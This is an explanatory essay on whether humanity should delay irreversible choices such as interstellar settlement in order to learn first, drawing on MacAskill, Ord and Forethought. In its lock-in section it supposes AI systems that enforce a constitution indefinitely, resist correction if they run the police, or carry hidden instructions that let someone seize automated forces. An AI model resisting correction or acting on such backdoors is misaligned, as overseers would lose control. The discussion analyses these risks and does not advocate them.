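# Whether to Gather Information Before Choosing Humanity's Long-Run Path

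## The question and the argument for learning first

Whether people should claim and settle other star systems is one of a few decisions that could shape civilisation for thousands of years or longer. The Milky Way holds roughly a hundred billion stars. Settlers who reached even a small share of them would carry their laws, values and ways of treating other creatures to places where people on Earth had little influence. The nearest star system is more than four light years away, so an order to turn back would take over four years to arrive, and the settlers could ignore it. Philosophers and economists have asked whether it would be premature to make such choices while people know so little about where they lead, and how to organise the learning that should come first.

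If a government or an alliance had to decide now, some of what it lacked would be factual knowledge, such as whether distant settlements would trade or fight, who would govern them, and what kinds of minds would live there. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay that argues for careful thought before such expansion, describes how unplanned settlement could lose most of the value at stake, either through ruthless competition for resources or because one settlement caused a cosmic-scale catastrophe.

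The deciders would also have no agreed way to value the result, so they could know every fact about a future settlement and still not know whether to found it. Totalism, a leading theory in population ethics, values a population by adding up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories subtract a threshold from each person's welfare before adding, so a life below the threshold makes the total worse even if it is mildly happy. If a settlement had ten billion people, each with a welfare of 1, a totalist would value it at plus ten billion. A critical-level theorist with a threshold of 3 would value it at ten billion times (1 − 3), or minus twenty billion.

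The deciders' own moral errors are harder to notice. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, recall that Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of universal democracy, also thought that women had no place in civil society and that the races differed in moral worth. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that settlers who left a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery across the galaxy, and that settlers who left today might take factory farming. We can infer from this history that present convictions probably include serious mistakes, but not which convictions they are. We also can't infer that people find such mistakes by sitting and thinking, since revolts, wars and political campaigns did a great deal to end slavery.

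Civilisation's *long-run path* is the broad course it follows over thousands of years or more, including who holds power and which values people pursue. An *irreversible choice* is one that later people could not undo, or could undo only with prohibitive difficulty. In an *information-gathering phase*, people put off irreversible choices while they study the questions that bear on them. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans in every kind of intellectual work. It could bring choices like settling other star systems forward by centuries, but it could also speed up the inquiry that should inform them.

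### From Bostrom to viatopia

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made an early version of this argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Since people do not yet know what a very good future would consist of, he argued, they should preserve and if possible improve humanity's ability to recognise value and to steer towards it. For Bostrom this was a reason to put existential risk first, meaning any risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia. Survival is necessary for learning but may not be enough, because a civilisation could survive and still make its most important choices early, with no chance to make them again. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, challenges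 Bostrom's rule that people who care equally about all times should make existential risk their only priority. It argues that many actions can substantially change the distant future in other ways.

William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, developed Bostrom's idea into a proposed stage of history. In his 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he described a society that has cut extinction risk to almost nothing and has far greater intelligence and technology than ours. This society does not settle other star systems while perhaps ten billion people spend ten thousand years working out what is of value. He called this period the *long reflection*. Proposals for its length range from centuries to millions of years, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection*. MacAskill argued for it partly on the grounds that people whose values lead them to want different final futures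 could mostly accept a period of inquiry as a shared goal and work together to reach it.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interview passages in which MacAskill says what he would include in such a period. He favours things that look good on almost any moral view, such as more empathy, better knowledge of the world, more time and more cooperation. Though sympathetic to the view that moral questions have correct answers, he said it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred that AI systems supply the arguments and people keep the judgement, or hand it over only gradually. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, put on its research agenda the open question of whether humanity's situation warrants a long reflection and, if so, how to implement it.

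Toby Ord, who developed the proposal alongside MacAskill, saw no need to hurry. Whole galaxies recede beyond reach every year, but Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, put the relative loss at only about one part in five billion a year. His grand strategy for humanity has three phases, which *What is existential security*, a commentary that quotes the book at length, sets out in order:

1. reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low;
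2. hold the long reflection;
3. achieve humanity's potential.

The first phase involves two kinds of work. One is preserving humanity's potential by getting out of immediate danger, which Ord compares to fighting the latest fire. The other is protecting that potential by changing norms and institutions, which he compares to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat.

Some arithmetic explains why security comes before reflection. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, on *The Precipice*, reports. If that rate persisted, humanity would get to the end of a thousand-year reflection only about 16 per cent of the time, since (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16. A risk of 1 per cent per century is far better, but if it never fell, catastrophe would still come after 100 centuries on average. What changes the picture is a risk that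 keeps falling. If each century's risk is a tenth smaller than the last, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905.

Ord asks for a strict budget of risk over the whole future, and he regards zero risk as impossible. He thinks humanity needs enough confidence in the broad shape of its aim before each bold step that might permanently fix part of the future, but it can act before it finishes reflecting.

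By January 2026, MacAskill had come to treat the long reflection as one version of a more general idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines *viatopia* as a society that has not reached a near-best future, and may not know what one would look like, but is on course to reach it. Similarly, a teenager with no career in mind can still see that a good education keeps options open, and people lost in the wilderness can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know which way to walk. The change from his earlier position is smaller than it may seem, since in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill* he had already called the long reflection an "indirect" utopia, to come before any drastic step such as spreading to the stars.

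MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, the attempt to work out an ideal end-state and aim at it. Since Plato's *Republic*, writers have designed scores of perfect societies that look dystopian to later readers, and he expects today's designs to fare no better. He made the same point in a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. According to its accompanying summary, people who lock in their best guesses now risk making errors permanent before they can see them.

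He also contrasts it with what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, in which people solve the most urgent problems of the day one by one, with no larger picture of where society should go. MacAskill sees much to like in this approach, but objects that superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and somebody would have to rank them. People would have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow down and invest in wisdom and security. Piecemeal reformers also rely on seeing the results of a small change and correcting it, which they can't do if the change is irreversible.

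MacAskill offers a provisional list of *societal primary goods* rather than a blueprint, adapting John Rawls's term for things that rational people want whatever else they want. The list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, technological capability, gains from trade, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to coordinate well enough to avoid war. He adds conditions for steering: open options, people who are able and motivated to reflect on their values, debate in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. These goods and conditions can conflict. More technological capability means somebody can launch a settlement fleet sooner, and institutions that nobody can easily overturn are already a modest commitment about the future.

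### The argument in five premises

Behind all these proposals is an argument that one can state as five premises:

1. Some choices that people may soon face are irreversible.
2. People do not know enough about where those choices lead, or about how to value the results.
3. Inquiry could reduce that ignorance in time to affect the choices.
4. What people would learn is worth more than the delay would cost.
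5. People can hold the choices open without taking an equally irreversible step.

The conclusion is that making those choices now would be premature, meaning that waiting to learn is possible and better in expectation than choosing today.

Irreversibility (premise 1) matters because people can often learn from a reversible choice by making it. The word "soon" in that premise also needs defending, since nobody is about to leave for another star. Nearer choices provide some support. *How to make the future better* gives the chance to grab unowned resources within the solar system as a reason space governance could be important. The notes to an episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord* suggest that SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and raise the possibility that the country could use this lead to lock rivals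 out of space. That is a forecast about one company's rocket, and a state with such a lead might not use it. For choices on Earth, *Carving up the future* identifies treaties, constitutions and transfers of power as moments whose outcomes have tended to last. It gives a convention on governing AI, or AI companies handing control of themselves to their own systems, as possible future examples.

Premise 3 is a separate claim from premise 2 (ignorance) because people can be ignorant of things that no amount of study would reveal. *For A Deep Reflection* defends premise 3 by arguing that anyone who thinks more reflection would not improve big decisions should probably favour less of it, since it would be a strange coincidence if people already reflected exactly the right amount. This argument works against someone who dismisses reflection altogether, but it is weaker against someone who thinks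 that returns diminish quickly, or that reflection helps with facts and hardly at all with values. A commenter on the essay raised a stronger objection, which is that each step of reasoning may contain an error, so a long chain of reasoning that is never tested against the world becomes less reliable as it grows. The commenter would reflect while expanding, and would not let reflection delay expansion much. But if settlement is irreversible, the first settlers are part of the test, and a bad result would come too late to help them or anyone they had harmed.

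Premise 4 compares the losses from delay with the value of what is learned. Ord's figure of one part in five billion suggests that delay loses little if receding galaxies are the only loss, although people who wait also risk dying or suffering catastrophe in the meantime. Knowledge has no value for a decision that would be the same without it, and it does little good if the people who have it don't get to decide. Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA excerpts, makes a related argument against protecting humanity's survival and leaving moral philosophy to our descendants. He argues that if careful and open-minded people end up in control, they will have avoided most bad futures anyway. The more likely disasters are ones in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. Gloor was criticizing how much weight people give to option value when they rank extinction risk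 against other causes, though he accepted that it counts for something. His point also applies to learning first, because anyone who counts the benefits of wiser decisions in its favor has to give some reason to expect that wiser people will make them.

Holding the choices open (premise 5) takes effort when many actors could close them. According to the EA Forum, critics of the long reflection argue that making the world safe enough for it would require large, irreversible decisions about space, governance and human enhancement, which are the matters people were meant to reflect on first.

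### What a defender and a critic each have to establish

Whether the argument succeeds depends on the choice, and may also depend on who is choosing. For star settlement, it is easy to defend the premises that the choice is irreversible and that people know too little, but keeping every capable group at home may be very hard. If governments draft a treaty on AI, they may be able to include an expiry date and an amendment procedure. The treaty would then be reversible, and they could learn by trying it. Deflecting a large asteroid on course for Earth would irreversibly change the rest of history, but people already know enough to act. If a single state is racing to claim resources in the solar system, waiting may only hand the choice to a rival, in which case premise 5 fails. The premise might hold for the same choice if the leading states could make a binding agreement to wait.

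A defender therefore has to establish all five premises about the same choice, for the same decision-makers and over the same period. Ten thousand years of study could plausibly produce progress in ethics, and a five-year pause would sacrifice little and might be enforceable, but a defender cannot assume that the short pause would bring the progress expected from the long one. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted inquiry might at some point achieve more in a few years than unaided people could in a thousand. That would help with choices made after such systems exist and people have reason to place some trust in them. It would help less with choices that people may have to make beforehand, such as who controls those systems.

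A critic can defeat the argument for a given choice by showing that one premise is false, but has to specify the premise and the choice. Doubts about whether philosophers ever converge count against inquiry into values, but not against inquiry into physics or the stability of settlements. What people should do instead also depends on which premise fails. If the choice turns out to be reversible, they should experiment. If inquiry cannot help in time, they have to choose on present knowledge, perhaps by a compromise that hedges between moral views. MacAskill has considered one such compromise, which would divide the universe into ten billion shares, one for each person alive, and let the owners trade. He thought the result might be pretty good, but that if some moral view is correct, many of the owners could miss it. Such a division would itself be irreversible if anyone could enforce it.

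Defeating the argument for waiting also does not show that going ahead is right. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all five together a chance of about 33 per cent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That person should doubt that learning first is the right policy. But to justify settling now, they would still have to show that it has better prospects than waiting, using the same poor knowledge of consequences and values that made the question hard.

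## Which choices would be hard to undo

Premise 1 requires that the choice be irreversible. Whether it is depends on how hard it would be to undo, who could undo it, and how long they would be able to.

### Degrees of irreversibility

MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Some effects fade once people stop sustaining them, while others last until someone deliberately reverses them. If campaigners get politicians to worry about an issue and later decide the campaign was a mistake, other issues will probably push it off the agenda before long. If the politicians would have noticed the issue anyway, the campaigners only made them notice it sooner. MichaelA expects fading to undo more of the effect than deliberate reversal in most such cases, because it is hard to talk people out of a concern without misleading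 them.

With choices about the long-run path, people can rely less on fading, so a lot turns on whether anyone will try to reverse the choice and whether they would succeed. Let *w* be the chance that somebody makes a serious attempt in a given year, and *p* the chance that an attempt works. If both stay constant, the choice lasts on average

1 / (w × p) years.

People might try to repeal an unpopular tax once every five years (w = 0.2) and succeed half the time (p = 0.5), so the tax would last about ten years. A police state whose opponents rise up once a decade and win one time in a hundred would last about a thousand years. A regime whose subjects want to overthrow it once in a million years would last about a million years, even if every attempt succeeded.

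Irreversibility is *physical* when the laws of nature keep p close to zero. Suppose a probe leaves at 99 per cent of the speed of light and its owners regret the launch a year later. A recall order sent by radio would take 99 years to catch up with the probe, and would work only if the builders had designed the probe to obey it. Irreversibility is *institutional* when people want to change course and the laws of nature allow it, but a police force, a court or an automated army stops them. It is *motivational* when the people with the power to change course no longer want to, so that w is close to zero.

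Motivational irreversibility makes the usual term, lock-in, hard to define. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that the word suggests a state nobody can escape, but some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change society and never will. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), under which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. This is broader than Riedel's earlier definition, recorded in *what is lock in*, which applies only when a single AI decision-maker with stable values governs the world. On the broader definition, the United States or China coming to dominate the world could lock something in, even if the winner's form of government later changed many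 times.

The broader definition has no sharp boundary, since "notable" uncertainty is a matter of judgement. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complained that MacAskill's earlier writing ran separate ideas together under the term. MacAskill now mostly speaks of persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that could easily not have happened, last for a good fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good we should expect the future to be. He estimates, from personal judgement rather than a model, that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

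### How advanced AI could make choices last

History gives some reason to doubt that anyone could fix the future for long. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. MacAskill replies that past unpredictability doesn't rule out a lasting outcome, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always settles. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, could not choose their successors' values, made mistakes, or fell to rebels, rivals, disasters and new inventions. He argues that advanced AI could remove most of these causes within years or decades.

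Finnveden and colleagues make the most detailed case that values could last. They argue that AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms most skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks) would make two things technically feasible. People could preserve a detailed statement of almost any values without error, and they could build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. MacAskill's Forethought essay sets out how a dominant power could do this with a constitution of its choice:

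1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
2. give the AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by making every military and police system obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building systems that don't;
3. store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, in many places;
4. reload the original from time to time, and have it check that later systems still hold the original goals.

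Step 4 deals with drift. This regime could ask the equivalent of James Madison what he meant, whereas the US Supreme Court has to interpret it.

Copying is the easy part. If ten sites each had a 1 per cent chance per year of losing their copy, and the others replaced any lost copy within the year, the chance of losing all ten in one year would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. This assumes that the failures are independent, which they would not be if a war or a software fault reached every site. Step 1, giving advanced AI exactly the intended goals, is more doubtful. When *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reviewed the problem, nobody had a widely accepted method of doing this. If that step went slightly wrong, people might still not get their choices back, because the copies would preserve the error too.

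Loyal automated forces would make step 2 possible. Dictators today depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can abandon them. A ruler with drones and robots that always follow orders would need far fewer supporters, and could use AI surveillance and lie detection alongside them to find dissenters early. This lowers p. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated forces also make coups more likely, because someone who inserted a hidden instruction into the systems could capture the whole army at once.

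Binding commitments could lead to similar results without a dictator. Two countries could sign a treaty and build their automated forces so that neither side could break it, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to verify this. Such a treaty might prevent a war, but it could also still bind both sides after they had come to regret it. A government could also bind itself alone, for example to retaliate against a nuclear attack even when retaliation would hurt its own people. An expiry date can avoid much of the danger, but a threat often works better when the other side believes it is permanent.

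Shaping what future minds want could be hard to undo, because those minds may not want to undo it. Most of them will probably be AI systems whose makers choose what they want, and parents may one day be able to choose some of their children's preferences. People might also alter their own. A believer could make it impossible for evidence to shake his faith and add a desire never to remove the change. MacAskill thinks social pressure could spread this practice well beyond extremists, as people compete to show how firmly they reject views their community finds repugnant. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely approved of him would not need surveillance. Moral views could also become fixed without a dictator. If they improve partly because the old die and the young start afresh, a well-meaning generation that designs its successors to agree with it may end that process.

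A world government would have no foreign rivals to conquer it, outgrow it or show its citizens a better alternative. According to Forethought, a stable balance of power could have the same effect if defending territory became so much easier than attacking it that borders stopped moving. Invention would also eventually slow, so regimes would no longer have to cope with unforeseen technologies.

Rulers need not have all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for ten years, uses them to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure forty more. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose the risk of losing power is 10 per cent in the first term and halves each time the term doubles. The chance of never losing power is then

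0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81.

If the risk had stayed at 10 per cent per term, the government would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, and would eventually have fallen. Ord relies on the same kind of falling risk to keep humanity safe from catastrophe, but it would protect a tyranny just as well. With a falling risk, the point of no return could also come before the technology for permanent control exists. MacAskill thinks the American founders might turn out to have passed that point, if the United States reaches superintelligence first and AI systems then enforce institutions based on the founders' ideals.

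These arguments are about technology that nobody has yet used in this way. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in a weak point of his case in *Weak point in "most important century"*, because his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-In* has since argued more fully that lock-in is feasible, but not that anyone would try it. The historical evidence on that question is better. MacAskill cites the Albigensian Crusade, in which the Pope's forces killed about 200,000 people to wipe out the Cathar sect, and the purges of Stalin and Pol Pot. People who acquire power usually try to keep it, and he sees no reason they would stop once they could keep it indefinitely.

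### Four candidate choices

The choices that people discuss under premise 1 differ a good deal in how hard they would be to undo.

| Choice | Cost of undoing it | Who could undo it | How long they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstellar settlement | Pursuit or war across light years | The settlers; the senders only if the probes obey them | Until launch, or until the probes stop obeying |
| Values of the most powerful AI systems | Retraining at first; possibly a war later | Whoever controls the systems | Until the systems can resist, or their controllers lose the wish to change them |
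| A global constitution | An amendment, or a revolt with no foreign help | Whoever the amendment rule names | Until enforcement no longer depends on people |
| Creating superintelligence | Suppressing the hardware and knowledge everywhere | Major governments together, then perhaps only the first project | Possibly months or years |

Interstellar settlement is the clearest physical case, and it may take little effort once industry has spread through the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. Each probe would carry the machinery and information to build a civilisation, but no living people. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* argues that a single craft would probably start a self-sustaining expansion that ends in independent civilisations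 across the galaxy. To reverse this, the senders would have to persuade or defeat many societies, most of which did not exist at launch.

The division of the stars might last even longer than the settlers' customs. If defenders have the advantage, whoever first holds a star system can keep it. Giving each system to whoever reaches it first would then favour the group that was most powerful at the time of launch, while an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons to expect defence to win. Attacking over such distances would take a lot of resources and gain little, and defenders could surround a system with dust that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. They admit, though, that they know of no standard treatment of the question. If attackers had the advantage, the first division could be reversed, but through wars between star systems.

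Earthly law would give the senders little control. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, notes that the Outer Space Treaty limits states' territorial expansion while requiring them to oversee private organisations, and he reviews the physical limits on governing across interstellar distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a technical substitute, in which every probe would carry a superintelligence that stops the colony from sending out further probes to seize what belongs to others. The senders would keep this one form of control for as long as the nightwatchman worked. But the rules about who owns what would be hard to change after launch, so the senders would replace some physical irreversibility with institutional irreversibility.

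The values of AI systems are still fairly easy to change, because developers can retrain or replace models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks what would have happened if people had trained powerful AI systems in the 1960s, when many of them would have seen nothing wrong with building in the prejudices of the day. The outcome would have depended on who could retrain the systems later and whether they wanted to. The review suggests that, with persuasive AI in wide use, people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which systems they talk to most. Developers could then still correct a system's values long after the public had stopped seeing anything wrong with them. If AI systems also ran the police and the army, they might be able to resist correction.

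A global constitution can be written so that it is easier or harder to undo. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which describes itself as work in progress, favours an explicitly interim arrangement for any international AGI project, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began this way. One of the note's examples shows why a permanent text would be risky. If each person had one vote, a country could take control by creating vast numbers of digital citizens, so the note recommends fixing each country's share of the votes. But fixed shares would match the actual population less well over time. An interim arrangement allows people to correct this, unless the countries that gained most from the first version have used the interval to make themselves impossible to outvote.

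The hardest thing to undo about superintelligence may be who controls it. The same Forethought note argues that the first project to build AGI must decide whose instructions the system follows, and will most likely choose its own governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project could automate the economy, disarm other powers and stop anyone else from catching up. It might hand power back, for example by releasing the model, but that would be the project's decision. None of this follows if progress is slow or competitors are only months behind, and nobody knows how fast or concentrated progress would be. A fast, concentrated advance could also give one organisation control over the other three choices (settlement, AI values and a world constitution) within a few years.

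When Forethought published MacAskill's essay in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77 per cent chance that AGI, on one definition, would arrive by 2045. That supports the "soon" in premise 1 for AI values and for superintelligence. The case that a constitution or settlement will come within a few decades also depends on the rapid industrial growth that MacAskill expects to follow AGI.

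### The objection that every choice is irreversible

In one sense nobody can undo any action, because nobody can make it never have happened. Large changes are also harder to undo than small ones. A critic can therefore argue that premise 1 leads to a general rule of delaying large changes to keep options open. Following such a rule in the past would have held back the Industrial Revolution and much social and moral progress.

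MichaelA asks how much of an action's effect would remain if people later regretted it and changed their behaviour accordingly. Irreversibility in the literal sense need not worry anyone. By MichaelA's test, much moral progress was easy to reverse, sometimes too easy. France, for example, abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. A rule against irreversible choices would not have required anyone to delay abolition.

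The Industrial Revolution is a harder case. Great Britain had about three and a half times as many people in 1901 as in 1801, and it could not have fed them by going back to farming and handicrafts. Industrialisation was therefore very hard to reverse, and a defender of premise 1 should admit that. But it left many people able to correct its effects. It started in one country while others watched, and later governments could still pass laws on factory hours and smoke. A constitution that AI systems enforce for ever, or a population whose makers designed it to be content, would leave nobody able to correct anything. The premise should apply most strongly to choices like these, which take away the power to fix later mistakes as well as the present one.

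Some large changes still count as irreversible on this account, but premise 1 alone does not forbid them, because the other four premises must also hold. Someone in 1780 could have accepted that industry would permanently change the world and still asked what people would learn by delaying it. Things went well on the whole, but that is no argument against caution in 1780, because people at the time could not have known that they would.

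### How doing nothing can close options

People can also lose options without anyone choosing to give them up. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and the systems influence institutions. In the model, values can converge on a consensus that is worse for most or all of the groups involved, and change slows with each turn of the loop. The effect is stronger in networks with a few very well-connected members, because values that become fixed among those members spread to everyone else. Having developers set the values does not solve the problem, because it also pulls the groups together and makes subcultures less distinct. Because the model is mathematical, it shows that such drift is possible without establishing that it is happening among real users.

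Competition can remove options faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe races in which the countries or companies least concerned with safety or ethics grow fastest, and the more careful ones lower their standards to keep up. They also describe people handing one job after another to AI systems that do the work better. Each handover may be voluntary and sensible, but together they leave people with little influence over their governments and economies. This outcome could be about as hard to reverse as a deliberate transfer of power, even though nobody would have decided on it.

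A rival can take away a choice with a single action. Russia's territory grew fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better weapons, and modern Russia still draws much of its power from that land. The gains in space could be far larger. *How to make the future better* mentions that whoever takes the solar system's unclaimed resources could gain a billion times the energy Earth receives from sunlight. Holding back therefore works only if rivals hold back too, perhaps under a temporary agreement.

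Even if AI agents able to replace workers completely are inevitable, that does not settle when they arrive, who controls them or what laws they operate under, and any of these could lock in. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) claims that such agents are inevitable and that the only real choice is whether to hasten them or wait for others to build them, which would make holding back pointless. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil were writing for Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs and has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

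Delay can also mean losing the chance to make a reversible arrangement. MichaelA warns that postponing an action sometimes means missing the only time it was possible, and that a pause in AI development could itself lock something in. Agreements to share power after AGI are a likely example of an action that can't be postponed, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think they are feasible only if countries work on them before AGI arrives. Each country has a reason to accept limits on the winner while none knows who will lead, but a country that is clearly ahead has much less reason to sign.

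## What is not known, and how it could be learned

Ignorance makes people more likely to choose badly in most choices about the long-run path, though not knowing who will lead may help rival countries agree to share power. Premise 2 is that people know too little to choose well, and premise 3 is that inquiry could change this in time. Whether these premises hold depends on the kind of ignorance, because study removes some kinds much more easily than others.

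### Four kinds of ignorance

Suppose an alliance of governments is deciding whether to found settlements around a hundred stars. Its *empirical* ignorance is ignorance of facts, such as whether a civilisation spread across those stars would be stable. Engineers can calculate the resources needed for an attack across ten light years, and historians can compare how long past colonies stayed loyal. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. The engineers' calculation takes only reasoning. Finding out how the settlers' great-grandchildren will treat their neighbours is more like a drug trial, because a simulation of their society would be only as good as its programmers' assumptions about people.

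The alliance is *morally* ignorant if it does not know what would make a settlement good. It cannot learn this by measurement. Argument may help, but philosophers disagree about how much.

*Unawareness* means not having thought of some possible outcomes, as opposed to being unsure how likely they are. In 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley presented a new refrigerant, one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). He inhaled some and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Those were the dangers chemists knew to look for. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, an outcome Midgley had never thought of.

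Study reduces unawareness only when somebody hits on the missing idea, but people can estimate roughly how much they have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Two teams could likewise draw up separate lists of ways a settlement programme might go wrong. If one team found 40, the other found 50, and 20 were on both lists, the estimated total would be

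40 × 50 / 20 = 100.

Between them the teams would have found 70 and missed about 30. This assumes that they searched independently and that every item was equally easy to find. Real teams share blind spots, so the true number missed would probably be higher. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests testing forecasting methods instead. Researchers could compare fields where newly discovered considerations have rarely overturned earlier conclusions with fields where they often have, and see which methods still work where such discoveries are common.

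The alliance may also not know *what an outcome is like* until somebody lives it. L. A. Paul, an American philosopher, calls an experience transformative when a person can't know beforehand what it will be like and living through it changes what they value. Her examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, draws on Paul to argue that an AI system can usefully estimate someone's chances in a career but can't settle what it will mean to become the person who has it.

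Suppose the settlers would live as digital minds. Volunteers could go first and report back, but the change might alter the standards by which they judged it. Even if 95 per cent of them said they were glad, the alliance would still have to decide whether to trust their present values or their earlier ones. The alliance would also be choosing mainly for other people. It would need to know only how well digital lives go, not how they feel from the inside, but most of those people would not exist yet and nobody could ask them.

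### Two populations in opposite order

Now suppose the alliance has no empirical ignorance left. It knows that plan A would produce 10 billion people with a welfare of 10 each, and that plan B would produce 200 billion people with a welfare of 1 each. A life with a welfare above zero is worth living for the person who has it. If the critical-level theorist's threshold is 2, the values in billions are:

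| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 10 × 10 = 100 | 200 × 1 = 200 |
| Critical-level view | 10 × (10 − 2) = 80 | 200 × (1 − 2) = −200 |

The totalist prefers B, while the critical-level theorist prefers A and would rather found nothing than carry out B. A much lower threshold than the critical-level theorist's would still reverse the totalist's ranking. If the threshold is *c*, plan A is worth 10(10 − c) and plan B is worth 200(1 − c), so A is better whenever c is above 100/190, or about 0.53. B is worse than founding nothing when c is above 1. The alliance could therefore know everything about both plans and still choose the wrong one because it misplaced the threshold by half a unit, on a scale that nobody knows how to read precisely.

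Philosophers make progress on such theories by working out what else they imply. Totalists have to accept what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that however large and happy a population is, a sufficiently larger one would be better even if every life in it were barely worth living. Critical-level theorists avoid this, but they sometimes have to prefer creating one person whose life is bad to creating ten whose lives are mildly good. With a threshold of 2, for example, adding ten people with a welfare of 1 lowers the total by 10, while adding one person with a welfare of −5 lowers it by only 7. Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher who named this the sadistic conclusion, has also proved that no theory can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that most people find obvious. The proof shows that at least one of these conditions is false, but not which one to drop.

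Theories of welfare can diverge in the same way. *For A Deep Reflection* imagines a civilisation that maximises satisfied desires when what matters is pleasure. It argues that this civilisation would lose nearly all the value it could have had, because a highly capable civilisation gets far more of what it aims at than of anything else. The civilisation could reduce the loss by giving half its resources to each aim, which could secure perhaps half of the achievable value whichever theory was right. But it would need to know both theories to hedge in this way.

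### How reliable present judgement is

Past moral errors such as slavery are good evidence for premise 2, especially since, as *For A Deep Reflection* points out, people in earlier societies also thought they had avoided serious error. These errors are weaker evidence for premise 3, because people judge the past by present standards. Even if moral views had drifted at random for a thousand years, each generation would look back and see a long series of mistakes that it had finally corrected. The record therefore shows that confident moral views often don't last. To show that inquiry improves them, a defender of premise 3 needs some sign of improvement that doesn't assume today's views are correct. One such sign is that some old views rested on factual claims that turned out to be false, such as claims about the mental abilities of women.

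Forecasts are easier to check, since a grader can see whether the predicted event happened. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes a test he commissioned from Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy. He wanted people who had thought a good deal about the future but had not become famous by being right about it, so he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, in 475 files. Its researchers searched the files for predictions, by pattern-matching and by hand, and scored the predictions with help from contractors.

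For each prediction, they recorded its time horizon, whether it had come true, and whether it was about technology alone or about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for a prediction of something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient prediction with no trend behind it. They generally assigned undated predictions the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. The table covers predictions with horizons of at least 30 years, and its percentages exclude ambiguous cases.

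| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Technology alone | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

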